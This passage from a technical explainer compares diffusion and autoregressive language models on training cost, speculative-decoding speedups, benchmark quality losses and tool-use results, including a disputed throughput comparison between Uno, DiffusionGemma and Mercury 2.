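The rest of the reduction came from building the models differently. Block diffusion makes the task easier, because each block follows clean text. Ordinary block training sends both a clean and a noisy copy of the text through the whole network, which doubles the work. An encoder-decoder design avoids this by handling clean text in some layers and noisy text in the others. The table gives the computation needed relative to an AR model with the same score:

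| Block size | Single network | Encoder-decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 9.6 times | 7.8 times |
| 16 tokens | 7.8 times | 6.3 times |
| 8 tokens | 5.9 times | 4.6 times |
| 4 tokens | 4.1 times | 3.0 times |

Smaller blocks take less compute to train but leave fewer positions to generate in parallel. Wang and colleagues suggest choosing the block size to suit expected traffic, with about 32 tokens for 8 simultaneous requests and 8 tokens for 32 requests. These settings bring an H100 close to its ridge point. Their results cover only masked models with blocks of up to 32 tokens, whereas DiffusionGemma uses 256-token blocks and uniform noise. The trend suggests that training such a model from scratch would take more compute.

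The extra computation needed to train a diffusion model can be worthwhile when text is scarce. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on the same total number of tokens, repeating text when there wasn't enough of it. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion different tokens matched an AR model trained on 1.5 billion, probably because random masking creates a different prediction task each time the text is repeated. With plenty of fresh text, the AR models learned more from the same amount of training. A developer with a small specialised collection, such as clinical records or code in a rare programming language, might therefore accept the extra computation.

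## Can speculative decoding give the speed without the quality loss?

Speculative decoding keeps an AR model's quality and gets part of diffusion's speed. A fast drafter predicts several tokens, and the AR model checks all of them in one pass. The newest hybrid, which drafts by diffusion, runs a single request about 2.5 times as fast as plain AR decoding, compared with about 7 times for DiffusionGemma. The hybrid's advantage shrinks under load, but it is still faster than AR decoding at 64 simultaneous requests, where pure diffusion models are usually slower.

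### Draft and check

An AR model can check text much faster than it can write it. If the software feeds it four guessed tokens at once, a single pass gives the model's probabilities for the token at each of those positions, just as prefill does for a prompt. The software then goes through the guesses from left to right:

1. It compares the probability p that the main model gives the guessed token with the probability q that the drafter gave it, and accepts the token with probability min(1, p/q).
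2. At the first rejection, it discards that token and everything after it. It draws a replacement from the tokens the drafter had underrated, in proportion to p − q.
3. If it accepts every guess, the main model's probabilities after the last one supply an extra token at no cost.

This rule, which two research groups published in 2023, makes the output follow the main model's probabilities exactly, however poor the drafter is. Suppose the main model gives "tea" a 60% chance of being the next word and "coffee" 40%, while the drafter gives them 80% and 20%. The drafter proposes "tea" 80% of the time, and the software accepts it three times in four (0.6/0.8), so "tea" appears 60% of the time. The drafter proposes "coffee" the other 20% of the time, and the software always accepts it. The software also writes "coffee" whenever it rejects "tea", which happens 20% of the time, so "coffee" appears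 40% of the time in total.

In this example, the software accepted the drafter's guess 80% of the time. That rate is the overlap between the two sets of probabilities, found by adding up the smaller probability for each word (0.6 + 0.2). A bad drafter has more of its guesses rejected, which slows generation but doesn't reduce quality.

### How many tokens survive

If the software accepts each guess with probability a, and the drafter proposes k tokens, the average number of tokens from one check is

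tokens per check = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − a)

With four guesses and an 80% acceptance rate, the first guess survives 80% of the time, the first two 64%, the first three 51% and all four 41%. These add up to 2.36 tokens. The main model always adds one of its own, either a replacement or the extra token, which makes 3.36. The table shows how little longer drafts help unless the drafter is very accurate:

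| Acceptance rate | 4 guesses | 8 guesses | 16 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.4 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 4.1 | 6.1 | 8.3 |

Drafting also takes time. Suppose a small AR drafter needs 5% of the main model's pass time for each token. Four guesses add 20% to the time for each check, so decoding is about 2.8 times as fast as without speculation (3.36 ÷ 1.2). Sixteen guesses add 80%, and decoding is only 2.7 times as fast. If a drafter proposed all sixteen in a single 5% pass, at the same acceptance rate, decoding would be 4.7 times as fast. Doubleword's *Anatomy of a Diffusion Language Model* gives this as a motive for drafting by diffusion, since the time a small drafter takes hardly matters for a few tokens but becomes significant at around 20.

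Real acceptance rates also fall with position, and multi-token prediction (MTP) shows why. It adds small heads to the main model that predict the second, third and later tokens from the same internal results that produce the next one. A head predicting three tokens ahead must do so without the two tokens in between. If the text could continue with "New York" or "Los Angeles", the predictions can combine into "New Angeles", as they can when a diffusion model writes both words in one pass.

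EAGLE-3, a widely used speculative decoding method, drafts tokens one at a time with a small network of 0.4 billion parameters that takes the main model's internal results as input. Each drafted token can depend on the ones before it, but this also lets errors accumulate.

### Diffusion as the drafter

*Speculative Diffusion Decoding* (Christopher, Bartoldson and colleagues) proposed an early combination of diffusion and speculative decoding. DFlash, from 2026, uses a purpose-built diffusion drafter of about 1 billion parameters, which takes the main model's internal results as input and proposes a whole block in one pass. The DFlash paper reports more than 6 times the speed of AR decoding and up to 2.5 times that of EAGLE-3. The Orthrus paper reports speedups of up to 7.8 times for another hybrid that drafts by diffusion.

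Sahoo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion*, tested DFlash and EAGLE-3 on the same model, Qwen3-8B, and found much smaller gains. For a single request on an H200, plain AR decoding generated 176 tokens per second, EAGLE-3 up to 289 and DFlash 369. DFlash was 2.1 times as fast as AR decoding and 1.3 times as fast as EAGLE-3 at its best.

Both results could be right, because they depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. DFlash's developers recommend switching reasoning off for larger speedups, but Sahoo and colleagues left it on. With 16-token blocks, DFlash averaged 5.10 tokens per check without reasoning and 2.74 with it. If each check took the same time, 5.10 tokens per check would make DFlash about 4 times as fast as AR decoding. On HumanEval's short programs it averaged 10.1 tokens, which would make it nearly 8 times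 as fast. But switching off reasoning cut Qwen3-8B's average score across 12 benchmarks from 76% to 55%, so many users would not want the faster setting.

The same tests show why drafting a block in one pass helps. EAGLE-3 produced more tokens per check than DFlash, 3.48 compared with 2.74, because it checked up to 60 candidate tokens in a tree of possible continuations. But EAGLE-3 took about 12 milliseconds for each round of drafting and checking, while DFlash took about 7. Extending DFlash's blocks from 4 tokens to 16 raised its output only from 2.07 to 2.74 tokens per check, so most of the extra guesses were discarded.

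### One model that drafts and checks

A separate drafter needs its own memory and its own KV cache. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion avoids both by using one network for everything. NVIDIA first trained it as an AR model on 1 trillion tokens, then trained it further as a diffusion model on 300 billion. It can run in three modes:

- **AR mode** writes one token per pass, which suits a server with many simultaneous requests.
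- **Diffusion mode** fills in masked blocks over several denoising steps, with no AR check.
- **Self-speculation** drafts a block by diffusion and then checks it in AR mode, with the same weights but a different attention pattern.

A round of self-speculation takes two full passes of the network, so the 8-billion-parameter model's average of 6.82 tokens per round is 3.41 tokens per pass. Developers often report tokens per verification pass because a small drafter uses little compute, but that figure overstates the speedup when the drafter is as large as the model.

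The software can draft and check tokens in the same pass. How many of the k drafted tokens will be accepted isn't known until they have been checked, so the software inserts k blanks after each one. The pass fills in these blanks, and those after the last accepted token become the next draft. With k = 16, this adds 256 positions to the pass, which would be a heavy load on a busy chip.

Uno, which Sahoo and colleagues released in September 2026, also drafts and checks with one network, but leaves the AR model's weights unchanged. It adds a LoRA adapter to every layer, 0.35 billion extra parameters in all for Qwen3-8B. One round works as follows:

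1. The software adds a block of random tokens after the latest committed token.
2. In the draft pass, the network predicts the next token using the AR weights alone. It predicts the later tokens with the AR weights and the adapter together.
3. In the checking pass, the network uses the AR weights alone, and the software applies the acceptance rule.

The first token in each round comes from the autoregressive (AR) model, so it is always right, and the checking pass always adds one more. Even if the software rejects the first guessed token, the round yields two tokens from two passes, the same rate as AR decoding. With blocks of B tokens, a round yields at most B + 1 tokens.

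Uno limits diffusion to one denoising step per draft, starting from pure noise, so the model never refines a draft. Instead, the AR check rejects tokens that don't fit together. In DiffusionGemma, later denoising steps deal with those tokens.

To train the adapter, Sahoo and colleagues minimise the difference between the drafter's probabilities and the AR model's, which directly raises the acceptance rate. Training with this loss gave 2.39 tokens per pass, compared with 2.22 for a more conventional distillation loss. Training the adapter for Qwen3-8B took 32 hours on 32 H200s and used 14.7 billion tokens from a public collection of reasoning examples. When they trained Qwen3-8B itself on that collection, its HumanEval score fell from 94.4% to 77.8%. The adapter can't cause such a drop because it affects only the drafts.

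An adapter can also keep working after the model it drafts for changes. Sahoo and colleagues trained one for their own AR model, then changed the AR weights through extensive reinforcement learning without updating the adapter. Its yield fell only from 2.25 to 2.10 tokens per pass. This made the adapter useful during reinforcement learning, which spends much of its time generating answers to score, and it sped up training of the versions specialised in mathematics and programming by up to 40%.

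### Speed as the load rises

Speculative methods, like diffusion, lose some of their advantage as the chip fills up. Sahoo and colleagues measured this for Qwen3-8B on one H200 with 16-bit weights, using 1,024 prompt tokens and 8,192 output tokens. The table gives total throughput in tokens per second, with the best setting of each method at each load:

| Requests | Plain AR | EAGLE-3 | DFlash | Uno | Uno's gain over AR |
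|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 176 | 289 | 369 | 445 | 2.5 times |
| 4 | 653 | 906 | 1,296 | 1,420 | 2.2 times |
| 16 | 1,933 | 2,429 | 3,315 | 3,814 | 2.0 times |
| 64 | 3,662 | 4,944 | 5,351 | 5,733 | 1.6 times |

Uno was the fastest method at every load, but only 7% to 21% faster than DFlash. It also used less memory than the other two methods (122 gigabytes at its highest-throughput setting, compared with 130), because it uses one KV cache for both drafting and checking.

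Uno's best setting depends on how many requests it serves at once. For a single request, it drafts 16 positions and checks a tree of 32 candidate tokens, which uses arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. At 64 requests, it does best with blocks of 4 and one candidate per position. With trees of 60 candidates at that load, it reached only 2,004 tokens per second, well below plain AR decoding.

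Uno wastes far less computation than a pure diffusion model because its blocks are short. With blocks of 4, it computes 8 positions over two passes and commits 3.89 tokens, a token utilisation of 49%, compared with DiffusionGemma's 7.7%. The long replies in this test also helped. Halfway through, the KV cache for 64 requests totals about 48 gigabytes, three times the size of the weights. Plain AR decoding reads all of it to give each user one token, while Uno reads it twice to give each user almost four. Each of Uno's passes took about 1.2 times as long as an AR pass and produced 1.95 tokens per request, which accounts for the measured speedup of 1.6 times.

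At this reply length, 128 requests don't fit in an H200's memory, so the test stops at 64. With shorter texts, a larger batch could fit and the chip might become compute-bound. Uno could then be slower than AR decoding because it would do about twice as much arithmetic per token. The results therefore don't show that Uno is faster at every load.

The researchers also simplified how tokens arrive. They measured each method's average token yield on real benchmarks, then made it accept tokens at that rate in a separate speed test. This prevents short answers from making a model look fast, but it hides differences between easy and hard requests.

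Uno's abstract reports a speedup of up to 3 times, more than any of these results, which come from sampling with ordinary randomness. When the model always chose its most likely token instead, Uno's yield with the 32-candidate tree rose from 5.97 to 7.95 tokens per round, which may explain the larger speedup. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on the model family that includes Uno, gives the lower figures of 2.5 and 1.6 times.

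### The case for pure diffusion

Pure diffusion commits far more tokens per pass. In Sahoo and colleagues' own tests, DiffusionGemma averaged 17.56 tokens per pass against 2.7 for Uno. Its passes take much longer, but it still served a single request about twice as fast, at 836 tokens per second compared with 405 for the version of Uno built on their own AR model. A speculative method would need very long drafts and a very high acceptance rate to commit as many tokens per pass. Even at 90% acceptance, a draft of any length gives at most 10 tokens per check on average.

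Google also presents DiffusionGemma's freedom to change any position in the block as a strength. In speculative decoding, the AR model checks the draft from left to right and discards everything after the first rejected word, even if the ending was good. DiffusionGemma can replace the word and keep the ending. Speculative decoding also can't improve the quality of the AR model's answers. If that model sometimes commits to a wrong answer before working it out, it will do so just as often with speculative decoding.

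Sahoo and colleagues accept part of this argument. They point out that a diffusion model's text can improve with more denoising steps and might eventually surpass the AR model's. The AR check would then limit the output to the weaker model's quality, so the software should switch the check off. They leave testing this to future work, and for now the evidence mostly favours AR models on quality. When Google announced DiffusionGemma, it recommended the original Gemma 4 where quality matters most.

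### Uno's claim to beat DiffusionGemma and Mercury 2

Sahoo and colleagues also built a version of Uno on an AR model that they trained from scratch on about 23 trillion tokens. They call it an 8-billion-parameter model and claim that it outperforms both DiffusionGemma and Mercury 2 on every benchmark of tool use, programming and reasoning over long documents. The table gives some of the scores, in percent, and the speeds, in tokens per second, from the model's information page, the Institute of Foundation Models' *K2-Horizon-7B-Uno* (2026):

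| | Uno | DiffusionGemma | Mercury 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service with tools (τ²-Bench Telecom) | 90.1 | 68.1 | 71 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench v2.1) | 39.1 | 14.7 | 27 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 70.1 | 18.7 | Not available |
| Reasoning over long documents (AA-LCR) | 68.0 | 19.7 | 36 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 77.1 | 70.7 | 77 |
| Factual recall (AA-Omniscience) | 14.3 | 17.7 | 20 |
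| Speed of a single request | 405 | 836 | 769 |
| Highest total throughput | 5,255 | 1,136 | 1,197 |

Uno's lead is large on tasks that take many steps but small on short problems such as HumanEval, where it scored 95.2% and DiffusionGemma scored 95.1%. Uno trails both rivals on factual recall, so the paper's claim that it beats open diffusion models on every benchmark is slightly too strong.

These scores are weak evidence about the decoding methods, because the table compares three differently trained models. Uno's accuracy comes from its AR weights, and a plain AR model with the same weights would score the same. To measure how much diffusion lowers quality, researchers have to compare a diffusion model with the AR model it came from.

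The speed comparison has drawn an objection from Google. Brendan O'Donoghue, a Google researcher who co-wrote DiffusionGemma's launch announcement, disputes one of the baseline measurements. Both sides have a stake in the result, and the published details give several reasons to treat the throughput figures with care:

- **Precision.** Sahoo and colleagues ran DiffusionGemma with 16-bit numbers. The 8-bit speed that vLLM's developers measured on the same kind of chip is about 1.5 times as high, roughly the gain to expect from the lower precision. Uno also ran at 16 bits, so the comparison is even, but neither figure shows what a tuned service could reach.
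- **Tuning.** The researchers searched for Uno's best settings at each load but left DiffusionGemma's block at 256 tokens. They acknowledge that smaller blocks might raise its throughput, and argue that tuning would be pointless given its lower scores. An operator could also switch DiffusionGemma to AR decoding when the server is busy.
- **Mercury 2's load.** The figure for Mercury 2 comes from Artificial Analysis, which measured the public service from outside. The paper describes a similar figure, 1,154 tokens per second, as the speed for ten simultaneous requests. That is what ten customers received together, not the most that Inception's hardware can produce, so it doesn't support the paper's claim that Uno's maximum throughput is about 4.6 times as high.

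Nemotron's replies in these tests were also limited to 8,192 tokens, including up to 6,000 tokens of reasoning, while Uno's could be up to 131,072 tokens long. On long tasks, that difference alone could lower Nemotron's score by many points.

The disputed baselines cast more doubt on how large Uno's lead is than on whether it leads. In Google DeepMind's own measurements, DiffusionGemma is also slower than AR decoding once the chip is busy, so a method that speeds up AR decoding at 64 requests should beat it at that load.

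### What "lossless" promises

Lossless means that each possible reply has the same probability as it would if the AR model wrote it one token at a time. The wording can still differ, because two runs of the same model with random sampling usually give different texts, and rounding in the chip's arithmetic can change a reply even without randomness. In Sahoo and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B averaged 76.6% across 12 benchmarks on its own and 76.4% with a version of Uno, a difference within the margin of error.

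The guarantee holds only if the software applies the acceptance rule correctly. I-DLM, another hybrid based on Qwen3, has a variant that its developers argue is lossless. Sahoo and colleagues found that the released code always drafted the most likely token but checked it as though the drafter had chosen at random. In the example above, such a drafter would propose "tea" every time and the software would accept it three times in four, so "tea" would appear 75% of the time instead of 60%.

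The error lowered the average score by about one point, and the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 70.7% to 63.0%. With a correct sampler, the average score returned to about the AR model's level, but the number of tokens per pass fell from 2.17 to 1.84, because part of the original speedup had come from accepting tokens that the rule should have rejected.

The methods also differ in which model their output is faithful to. Nemotron's self-speculation can reproduce the output of its own AR mode exactly, but diffusion training had already changed the weights that this mode uses, so the check can't recover anything the model lost in that conversion. Uno and DFlash are faithful to the original AR model because neither changes its weights.

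A lossless method also doesn't make up for a poor choice of settings. DFlash is lossless with reasoning on or off because it matches what Qwen3-8B would have written in either mode. Turning reasoning off causes the 21-point drop in accuracy, but it also accounts for much of the speed. A lossless speedup is therefore hard to interpret without the model's score at that speed.

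## How much quality is lost?

DiffusionGemma scored lower than Gemma 4, the autoregressive (AR) model it came from, on all 20 benchmarks that Google DeepMind ran on both. On the 19 benchmarks scored out of 100, it averaged 8.8 points lower. The loss was only 0.4 points on school mathematics, where both models get almost everything right, but 19 points on competition mathematics. This is the cleanest published comparison of diffusion and AR generation because the two models share a design and DiffusionGemma's training started from Gemma 4's weights.

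### Retraining or decoding?

DiffusionGemma can also write one token at a time, from left to right, and these scores split each loss into two parts. Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma's left-to-right mode write in the same way, so the drop between them comes from retraining. DiffusionGemma's two modes use the same weights, so the drop between them comes from decoding. The table gives scores in percent for models that reasoned before answering:

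| Benchmark | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, left to right | DiffusionGemma, diffusion | Lost in retraining | Lost in decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 | 4.1 | 15.1 |
| Reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Extra Hard) | 64.8 | 59.1 | 47.6 | 5.7 | 11.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench-v6) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 | 5.7 | 2.3 |
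| Customer service with tools (τ²-Bench Retail) | 85.5 | 75.4 | 71.5 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 82.6 | 78.8 | 77.6 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Retraining and decoding each account for about half of the quality loss across all 19 benchmarks. Decoding accounts for 79% of the loss on AIME 2026, but 29% on LiveCodeBench and 28% on the customer-service tasks.

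How much of the loss comes from retraining and how much from diffusion depends on whether reasoning is on. With reasoning off, Gemma 4 scored 80.0 on AIME 2026, while DiffusionGemma scored 57.5 from left to right and 50.8 by diffusion. Retraining then accounts for 22.5 of the 29.2 points lost, the reverse of the result with reasoning on. AIME has only 30 problems, so 15 points amount to four or five of them. On LiveCodeBench without reasoning, DiffusionGemma scored slightly higher by diffusion than from left to right, 60.6 against 58.3.

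The decoding loss reflects both how well these weights learned diffusion and any loss that every diffusion model would have. Before retraining, Gemma 4's weights couldn't restore corrupted text, so no test can apply diffusion decoding to the original model. Retraining taught the model to denoise but weakened some of its existing abilities. Average answer length also fell at each stage, from 7,207 tokens for Gemma 4 to 5,184 for the left-to-right mode and 4,001 for diffusion, which could account for part of the loss at either stage.

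### What more steps can recover

The limit on denoising steps affects output quality. Bertolani and colleagues tested this on two older masked models, Dream and LLaDA, by giving them a fixed space of 1,024 tokens and varying the number of steps. Both models did badly at mathematics and programming with few steps, and improved steadily up to 1,024 steps, or one token per step. In a similar test, where LLaDA and its successor LLaDA 1.5 wrote in blocks, programming scores rose almost in proportion to the number of steps. GSM8K scores were less sensitive to the number of steps, and their gains slowed once the models took one step for every four tokens.

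Block length affected quality much less than the number of tokens accepted together. When the models took one step per token, blocks of 8 to 128 tokens gave similar scores on most tasks, with MBPP the main exception.

DiffusionGemma gains less quality from running more slowly. Its scores barely rise beyond 48 steps per block, even at a setting that accepts little more than one token per step. This suggests that conflicts between tokens accepted together don't cause most of the remaining loss, because such a slow setting should then have recovered much of it.

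Two things weaken that inference. The second stage of training specialised the model for few steps, so it may no longer be able to use many. Google DeepMind also ran that test only on GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench, leaving out AIME 2026, where decoding lowers quality the most. Kuleshov and colleagues observe that diffusion models can often give a good answer slowly but struggle to give one quickly. Their observation fits Dream, LLaDA and the first-stage DiffusionGemma better than the released model.

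Further training can make extra steps useful again. After Google DeepMind fine-tuned DiffusionGemma on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, the model took about 32 steps per block instead of 18. The BLEU score of its explanations, which measures overlap with the reference answers, rose from 10.8 to 20.7, but the accuracy of its yes, no or maybe verdicts rose by only one point.

### Shorter answers

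DiffusionGemma's answers are a little over half as long as Gemma 4's, which probably makes them less accurate. Reinforcement learning usually lengthens an AR model's reasoning, but the training that combined it with distillation shortened DiffusionGemma's answers. Google DeepMind lists this brevity as a limitation because the model misses the gains that longer reasoning usually brings. Switching off reasoning cut DiffusionGemma's average answer from 4,001 tokens to 829 and its AIME score from 69.1 to 50.8.

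However, answer length can't explain the whole gap. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 wrote 1,816 tokens per answer, less than half as many as DiffusionGemma with reasoning. It still scored higher on 17 of the 20 benchmarks, including AIME 2026 (80.0 against 69.1) and LiveCodeBench (72.6 against 69.1). DiffusionGemma did better on multilingual knowledge, one programming test and the airline tasks of τ²-Bench.

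With reasoning on for both models, DiffusionGemma finishes an average answer almost nine times as fast as Gemma 4 with multi-token prediction (MTP). With its reasoning off, Gemma 4 with MTP would need about 6.0 seconds for its 1,816 tokens, compared with 2.7 seconds for DiffusionGemma's 4,001. Gemma 4 can therefore give answers of roughly DiffusionGemma's quality in a little over twice the time.

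### Repetition and missing end markers

Some errors come from faulty generation rather than weak reasoning. The released DiffusionGemma still stutters occasionally, which Google DeepMind attributes to the small number of denoising steps. Its loops were much worse before the second stage of training. On one physics problem, the first-stage model derived the right formula, confirmed it three more times, then filled the rest of its token allowance with closing brackets and never gave an answer.

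Zhong and colleagues found the same fault in LLaDA 2.0 Flash, a masked model with 100 billion parameters. Few of its replies were repetitive, but each of those filled the whole 32,000-token window. In them, the model settled five to seven times as many tokens per step as usual, in nearly random order.

Mercury 2 scored 79.1 on Natural2Code, and DiffusionGemma scored 94.0. The loops that inflated Google DeepMind's speed estimate for Mercury 2 may also have lowered its score on this test, one of the programming tests where the loops were most noticeable.

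On questions about images, DiffusionGemma also sometimes leaves out the special marker that separates its reasoning from its answer, even when the reasoning is correct. Google DeepMind noticed this too late to fix it before release. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions with images, DiffusionGemma scored 54.3 with reasoning and 66.0 without, while Gemma 4 scored 73.8 and 72.5. The loss is 19.5 points with reasoning and 6.5 without, and the smaller figure is the better guide to what the model can do.

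### How other diffusion models score

Google DeepMind also tested three other diffusion models. The table gives scores in percent, and the average answer length over seven benchmarks:

| Model | AIME 2026 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench-v6 | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B (AR) | 88.3 | 82.3 | 77.1 | 7,207 |
| Mercury 2, high reasoning effort | 91.7 | 75.2 | 79.4 | 3,882 |
| DiffusionGemma 26B | 69.1 | 73.2 | 69.1 | 4,001 |
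| LLaDA 2.1 Flash 100B | 80.0 | 68.7 | 39.4 | 4,371 |
| Nemotron 14B, diffusion mode | 40.0 | 47.0 | 28.6 | 941 |

Mercury 2 beat Gemma 4 on competition mathematics and programming, with answers about as short as DiffusionGemma's, but on BIG-Bench Extra Hard it scored 48.9 against Gemma 4's 64.8. It solved nine in ten AIME problems, so DiffusionGemma's 69.1 is not the limit for fast diffusion models. These results don't show how much quality Mercury 2 lost to diffusion, because Inception hasn't published the model's size and there is no AR model with the same training to compare it with.

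LLaDA 2.1 Flash's scores look unreliable. The model solved 80% of the AIME problems but only 45% of GSM8K's school problems, and 6.8% of a similar set translated into several languages. A model that can solve competition problems should be able to solve school problems, so the answer format or test settings may have lowered its scores on the easier sets.

Independent researchers have mostly tested older and smaller models. Bertolani and colleagues compared five diffusion models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with AR models from the Qwen3 family, using one procedure for all. Some of the results were:

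| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (AR) | 87.4 | 63.4 | 64.8 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B (AR) | 81.2 | 72.0 | 62.6 | 2 |
| Fast-dLLM v2 7B | 83.4 | 69.5 | 49.0 | 1 |
| LLaDA 1.5 8B | 82.4 | 50.0 | 42.4 | 28 |
| Dream 7B | 77.8 | 57.9 | 57.0 | 75 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.4 | 33.5 | 40.6 | 46 |

The diffusion models scored 4 to 24 points below Qwen3-8B on GSM8K and MBPP. HumanEval is a less reliable guide, since the smaller Qwen3 model beat the larger one. On Sudoku, Dream and LLaDA, which can fill the grid in any order, did far better than the autoregressive models. Fast-dLLM v2, which writes in blocks from left to right, solved almost none of the puzzles.

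These are the best scores each model reached under any setting, so they reflect what the models can do more than how well they write when generating text quickly. In these tests, Dream needed about 1,200 times as many arithmetic operations as Qwen3-8B to answer GSM8K questions.

Zhong and colleagues tested more broadly, running eight masked models of up to 100 billion parameters on 58 benchmarks. The diffusion models scored lower overall than AR models of similar size, and those that came closest used small blocks. One of them, openPangu-7B-Diffusion, was most accurate with blocks of four tokens and only one token accepted per step, which gives up the parallelism that makes diffusion attractive.

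### Tool use and long tasks

The worst results come from agents, which take many actions in a row and react to what happens. Lu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows*, tested four diffusion models and two AR models in three simulated worlds, with household chores, science experiments and navigation puzzles. They also tested tool calling, in which a model has to name the right function and supply its inputs in a strict format. The table gives success rates in percent:

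| Model | Simulated worlds | Tool calling, overall | Tool calling over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (AR) | 45.0 | 57.8 | 12.5 |
| Ministral 8B (AR) | 31.8 | 39.5 | 4.0 |
| LLaDA 8B | 7.5 | 19.4 | 0 |
| Dream 7B | 3.4 | 13.6 | 0 |
| Fast-dLLM v2 7B | 3.1 | 15.0 | 0 |
| dLLM-Var 8B | 2.0 | 28.0 | 0 |

In the simulated worlds, the diffusion models often repeated the same failed action three or more times. In tool calling, most of them produced more malformed JSON than the autoregressive models did. Adding three kinds of automatic format checking didn't help much, and 86% of the outputs still failed.

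Lu and colleagues attribute the gap to parallel decoding, which they say weakens the dependence of later tokens on earlier ones. One of their tests gives this some support. A decoding rule that holds back uncertain tokens raised Fast-dLLM v2's success rate on household chores from 3.3% to 10.4%. But Qwen3-8B reached 76.1%, so the decoding rule accounts for little of the gap. The models also differ in their training. Dream, for example, started from the older Qwen2.5, and the researchers didn't test the diffusion models' weights with left-to-right decoding.

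DiffusionGemma's results show that diffusion models can succeed at such work. It completed 71.5% of τ²-Bench's retail tasks and 69.0% of its airline tasks, compared with 85.5% and 76.0% for Gemma 4. Most of the retail gap was also present when DiffusionGemma wrote from left to right.

Agent scores also depend heavily on the test set-up. On the telecom tasks, Google DeepMind measured 28.1% for DiffusionGemma, while Sahoo and colleagues, who built the rival Uno method, measured 68.1% for the same model. This 40-point gap is larger than any loss in Google DeepMind's comparison with Gemma 4.

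### Is the gap inherent?

Researchers disagree about whether parallel prediction must cost accuracy or whether today's diffusion models have simply had too little training of the right kind.

Zhong and colleagues call the gap "an intrinsic architectural limitation" because even a perfect network makes some error when it predicts dependent tokens separately in one pass. Tokens in larger blocks depend on one another more, so the error should grow with block size. The tests in which slower decoding improved Dream and LLaDA support this explanation, because only the number of steps changed and the weights stayed the same. Fu and colleagues likewise found that their Nemotron model lost accuracy as its blocks grew from 8 tokens to 32.

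However, the theoretical limit applies only to tokens settled in the same pass, so it disappears when the software accepts one token at a time. The limit may also be weaker for a model that can revise its tokens. Zhong and colleagues' comparison of block sizes is also weaker than it looks, because the models with small blocks differ from the others in training data and starting weights.

Google DeepMind attributes the quality gap to the way it trained DiffusionGemma. The model had no pretraining as a diffusion model, and a limited computing budget kept the first stage of conversion short. The second stage favoured speed over accuracy, and some design and data choices inherited from Gemma 4 may not suit diffusion. During the first stage, each doubling of training time raised scores by a similar number of points, with larger gains for answers with reasoning. That suggests longer training would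 have helped, but each further gain would have needed more training than the last, and nobody knows how long the trend would have continued. Google DeepMind also has an interest in presenting the gap as fixable.

The best evidence for the training explanation comes from Nemotron, which can write in both ways with the same weights. Fu and colleagues report these averages over ten benchmarks:

| Nemotron model | Left to right | Diffusion | Tokens per pass in diffusion mode |
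|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 55.5 | 52.9 | 1.91 |
| 8B | 63.6 | 63.2 | 2.57 |
| 14B | 67.5 | 66.5 | 2.74 |

The gap is 2.6 points for the smallest model and at most one point for the others. Fu and colleagues also raised diffusion accuracy on mathematics and programming from 54.2% to 70.3% by adding improvements one at a time to a plain block-diffusion training recipe. The largest gain, 7.5 points, came from continuing to train the model on next-token prediction alongside denoising. Longer AR training before the conversion added another 5.7 points.

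These results don't answer the question for faster models. Nemotron settled two or three tokens per pass, against nearly 20 for DiffusionGemma, and answered without a reasoning phase. Its averages also include large swings on small tests. On the 30-problem AIME tests, the 8B model's diffusion mode solved four more problems than its left-to-right mode in 2024 and two fewer in 2025. Nemotron shows that a diffusion model can come close to AR quality when it settles few tokens per pass, which is consistent with both explanations.

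Wang and colleagues found that diffusion models needed several times as much training computation to match an AR model, even when scored as if they revealed one token at a time. This scoring excludes conflicts between tokens revealed together. Learning to restore text in many orders is evidently harder than learning to continue it in one. More computation can make up the difference, but the gap persisted when the researchers trained with three times as much computation as in their largest earlier runs. These were small masked models trained from scratch, so the multiples don't apply directly to a converted model such as DiffusionGemma.

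Zhong and colleagues also noticed that LLaDA 2.0 Flash settled more tokens per step in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. They take this as a sign that better models will also be faster. But easy questions would produce the same pattern, since a model tends to answer them quickly and correctly.

Neither explanation accounts for the whole loss. About half of DiffusionGemma's average loss remains when it writes one token at a time, so parallel prediction can't be the direct cause of that half. In the other half, conflicts between tokens and incomplete training are hard to separate, because training determines how many tokens a model can safely settle together. Separating them would require training a large diffusion model for a long time, then comparing its quality at around 20 tokens per pass with that of an equally well-trained AR model. Kuleshov and colleagues note that nobody has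 yet trained a diffusion language model with as much data and computation as the leading AR models, and they list achieving both speed and quality among the field's open problems.

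## Can the output be steered and checked as well as left-to-right text?

A diffusion model can use the text on both sides of a gap and change an early word to fit a later one, whereas an autoregressive model can't revise a word it has already written. Strict formats are harder to enforce on diffusion models, because the usual method works from left to right and these models settle tokens out of order. Their reasoning could also be harder to check, though in tests so far DiffusionGemma's text was about as informative to monitoring software as Gemma 4's.

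### Filling gaps and editing

To fill a gap, the software keeps the known text in place, puts noise in the gap and runs the usual denoising steps, restoring the known tokens after each one. Predictions in the gap can then draw on the words before and after it. Editing works the same way. Yuan and colleagues point out that the software can corrupt only the positions that need to change and have the model restore them, without special training.

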